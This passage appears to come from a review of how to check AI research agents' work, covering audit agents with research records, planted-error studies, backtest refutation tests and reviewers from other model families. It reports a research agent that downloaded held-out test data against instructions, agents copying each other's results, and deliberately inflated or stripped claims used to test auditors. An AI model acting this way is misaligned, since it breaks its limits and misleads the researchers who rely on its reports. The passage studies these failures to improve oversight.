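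Alizadeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in choices of method. They measured the overlap between two analyses as the number of choices found in both, divided by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, 0.38 between Claude Code and the human teams, and 0.45 between Codex and the human teams. The two agents' analyses were therefore more like each other than like the human teams' analyses, even though the agents came from different companies. No agent's analysis exactly matched a human one.

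Agents can also lose what independence they have when they see each other's work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiment with 150 Claude Code agents. In early trials, some agents found and copied other agents' results, so the researchers had to isolate them. Later, the researchers showed every agent the five best-rated reports. The estimates moved much closer together, mostly because the agents imitated those reports rather than because they had found a reason to prefer the methods in them.

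## Review by a second agent or a human

Suppose an agent reports that a trading rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 after costs. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether the method makes sense and whether the figures agree with one another. To check whether the rule used future prices, the reviewer needs the code the agent ran, which may differ from the code it describes. The reviewer also needs the data to check whether bankrupt companies are missing from it, and a full history of attempts to tell whether the rule was the agent's first idea or its hundredth. Testing how the signal responds to a changed price requires being able to run the code.

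Most research systems offer less than this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 systems had published. It found code for 83% of the systems, but random seeds or records of what the agent did for only 38%. For about two-thirds, the developers disclosed how they had selected the reported result. This last figure is rough, because a second rater, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on only six of ten sampled systems. The survey did not test whether the published code still runs.

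### Checking a report against the research record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every query, containing the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the current code. A separate audit agent can search this record and answer questions about it, but in its review setting it cannot change anything.

To test the auditor, the researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the research look better, by inflating numbers, deleting caveats and describing validation that never happened. They did this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

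The score was F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. With the research record, the auditor scored 0.965, about what it would get by finding 24 of the 25 altered claims and raising one false alarm. With only the report, it scored 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged very few. That is reasonable, because nobody can tell an inflated number from a true one without checking the source.

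Auditors also did worse when the record was less orderly, as it was for two other research systems. In one case, the researchers had deleted a warning that a model had been chosen and evaluated on the same validation data. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

The audit agent also helped find an error that nobody had planted. In a project on the effects of protein mutations, it traced some stored predictions to a round in which the research agent had downloaded held-out test data, despite an instruction to avoid it. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

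### Fourteen errors against one

Queen and colleagues report that scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing by hand. They randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to the two groups and gave each researcher an hour to review the same paper, which contained 36 planted errors.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, research record and audit agent |
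|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The ratio of 14 is based on a single success in the first group, so a second success would have halved it. Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the planted errors, although the researchers had removed the easy ones.

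"Valid" here means a finding matched a planted error. GPT-5.6 Sol did the matching five times, and the researchers settled two doubtful cases by hand. The other 19 findings in the audit group could be false alarms or real flaws that nobody planted. The researchers didn't check which, so the study has no false-alarm rate. In one session, the audit agent withdrew an objection after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it, so at least one of its alarms was wrong.

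The first group was also not allowed to use AI tools, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the research record with the benefit of having an AI assistant. A third group with an ordinary coding agent and no record would separate the two.

### When every file contains the same error

The planted errors in that study misrepresented what the code or logs showed. A report on a backtest with data leakage can match the code and logs even though the result is false.

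Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this kind of case with an auditing system whose design *CrossAudit* (2026) describes. Scripts first check whatever a program can verify, and then a model from a different company than the author's reads the work. A script that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log. It flagged none of the 25 cases in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. The model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

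Scripts and models also found different faults in data. Of 140 faulty items, a script built from the data's documentation flagged 92 and a model flagged 65, but both flagged only 45 of the same items. The model also flagged 2.9% of the clean items.

Missing information is harder for a reviewer to notice than a mistake in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 AI systems. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure, and no system asked about either. A backtest report that omits how many rules the agent tried has the same kind of gap, so the reviewer should be told explicitly to ask for that number.

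### Trying to refute a result

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should look for ways a claim could fail rather than for more support. Repeated attempts at writing software tend to converge on a working program because each failed test rules out a wrong one, but repeated attempts at data analysis produce more and more analyses that fit the same data. They propose that a result should not count as complete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers rarely had time for this, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily.

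In a demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no relationship. Each produced the result it was asked for, using defensible methods. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found no statistically significant relationship (p = 0.855).

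These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% interval, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. An agent told to refute a claim can therefore succeed by choosing a weak test, which is data snooping in favor of a null result. A fair refutation needs a test chosen in advance that a true claim would probably pass.

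Fa and Culjak also argue that reanalysing old data cannot replace new measurements. Suppose people who exercise outdoors have more vitamin D and fewer symptoms, and the survey did not ask about exercise. No analysis of the survey can show whether vitamin D itself helps, but a trial that gives it to randomly chosen people can. For a backtest, the new measurements are future prices and real orders. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's result as a hypothesis until those measurements exist.

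This argument applies most strongly to confirming a claim. Old data are often enough to refute one. For example, if a trading rule works only when its program can read the next day's price, a reviewer can reject it without waiting for new data.

### Five refutation tests for a backtest

A reviewer can run the following tests with the code and data that the agent already has.

| Test | Warning sign | What it can expose |
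|---|---|---|
| Delay the signal by one period | The profit disappears | Look-ahead, bid-ask bounce, or orders filled at the signal's own price |
| Shuffle the dates | The rule still makes money | Look-ahead or faulty accounting, and data snooping if the agent repeats its whole search |
| Delete later data and recompute | Earlier signals change | Look-ahead in the code, including full-sample preprocessing |
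| Reverse the rule | The opposite also makes money | A rising market, survivorship bias or faulty accounting |
| Double the costs | The profit disappears | Dependence on a guessed cost |

In the earlier example of bid-ask bounce, a rule that bought at 99.95 and sold at the next trade appeared to earn 0.05 per share. If the rule has to wait one trade before buying, it buys and sells at 100.00 on average and earns nothing. The same delay would barely affect a rule based on the past year's returns. A real signal that lasts only minutes would also fail this test, so a failure is a reason to check the timestamps but doesn't prove there is an error.

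To shuffle the dates, the reviewer first subtracts each asset's average return, so that holding an asset earns nothing on average. The reviewer then puts the days in a random order, the same for every asset, rebuilds the prices and reruns the program. Past prices no longer help to predict later ones, so a sound rule should earn about nothing before costs. A rule that reads tomorrow's price will still make money, because the shuffled file still includes the next day's price. A single shuffle can produce a profit by luck, so the reviewer needs to run many. If the agent repeats its entire search on each shuffled file, the best scores show how well a rule can do by luck alone.

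Deleting later data, as in the automatic check described earlier, also exposes full-sample preprocessing. In the example of the share that rose from 10 to 50 dollars, deleting everything after the first year lowers the average from 30 to 10, so the purchase at 10 disappears.

A reviewer can reverse a rule in two ways. The first is to swap its purchases and sales. Before costs, each version should lose exactly what the other gains, so if both make money, the program has an error, such as buying at each day's lowest price and selling at the highest. The second is to buy when the rule's condition is not met. This was described earlier as a check for a rising market, but it can also reveal a profit that came from testing only companies that survived.

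Doubling the costs matters most for rules with small profits. If a rule earns 0.08% per trade before costs of 0.05%, doubling the costs turns a gain of 0.03% into a loss of 0.02%. Doubling has no effect if the backtest includes no costs.

None of the five tests can detect a language model's memory of the test period or recover companies that are missing from the data. It is also unclear how often research agents run such tests, because Ding and colleagues did not record them. The closest evidence in their survey comes from nine systems that use each result to choose the next step. An outside measurement guided that choice in only one of them, a materials-research system built before language-model agents existed.

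### Model critiques of plans and papers

A second agent can also review a plan before anyone runs code. *SoundnessBench* contains 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers removed the results and labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' scores. With an ordinary prompt, 12 models on average approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones.

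Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are unsound. At those rates, the models would approve about 15 of the unsound proposals and 73 of the 80 sound ones. Unsound proposals would then make up 17% of those approved, only slightly less than the 20% before review.

The aggressive prompt mentioned earlier cut approvals of unsound proposals to 20%, but it also made the models reject most of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, rejecting 72% of the unsound proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones.

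The conference reviewers had seen the results but the models had not, so the researchers asked 12 experts to judge 327 of the proposals without results. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that the experts considered unsound. The models do notice obvious faults. When the researchers inserted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

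Reviews of finished papers look better at first. *E3* (Chaudhuri, Jain and Mundra, 2026) compared a reviewing tool of the same name with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human reviewers on 100 ICLR papers. Another model merged all the issues they raised into a list of 4,598. E3 raised 90% of these at least in part, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4, 73% for Claude and 61% for the human reviewers.

This measure rewards reviewers that report many flaws, even if some are not real. Suppose two reviewers find the same ten real flaws, and one of them adds ten invented ones that the judging model accepts. That reviewer scores 100% and the other scores 50%. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so it is uncertain how much of E3's lead comes from better reviewing.

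GPT-5.4 raised 84% of the issues about how a method works, but only 54% of the 71 issues about data integrity, the category closest to the errors in a backtest. It had only the text of each paper, where problems with the data are hard to see.

### Reviewers from another model family

If AQuA's reviewing agent shared a blind spot with the agent whose work it reviewed, as Guo and colleagues believe, a reviewer from another model family should catch more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that a model accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

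A reviewer from another model family offers only partial protection, however. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge the same claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. By the formula in the previous section, two such models are equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones.

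*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by fresh copies of Opus found 43% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 57%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another developer, did no better than a copy of Opus.

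Dong compared reviewers of scientific code that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote. Each reviewer read the code eight times, and a single serious objection counted as a flag.

| Reviewer | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the author | 26% | 18% |

GPT-5.6 Terra objected more often than the author's own model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It also distinguished faulty from correct code fairly well, while Haiku barely did. But Haiku is a small, older model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of model family from that of ability.

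On general-purpose code, Dong replaced GPT-5.6 Terra as the reviewer with a stronger model from the same developer as the model that wrote the code. When only serious comments counted, the replacement flagged about 4% of the faulty programs, compared with 30% for Terra, and 3% of the correct programs, compared with 16%. When minor comments counted too, the replacement flagged 59% of the faulty programs and Terra 35%, though the replacement also flagged more of the correct ones. Which reviewer catches more faults therefore depends on whether somebody acts on the minor comments.

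Using several models seems to catch more errors. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors. The best single model found 71 of the 100 errors, while all the general-purpose models from three developers together found 91. Together they also made more than 3,000 comments on ten papers. Many of the comments were probably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were correct.

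*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports a case from real research in which a reviewer from another model family found a flaw in a draft's main causal claim. The researchers and the reviewers from the original family had all missed it. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

Song and Dong both used work written by Claude models, so their results don't show whether GPT models are better reviewers in general or only better at reviewing Claude's work. To find out, a study would also need to have both Claude and GPT models review work by GPT models. None of these studies used backtests, so we don't know whether a reviewer from another model family would have noticed that AQuA's signal divided by the whole day's volume.
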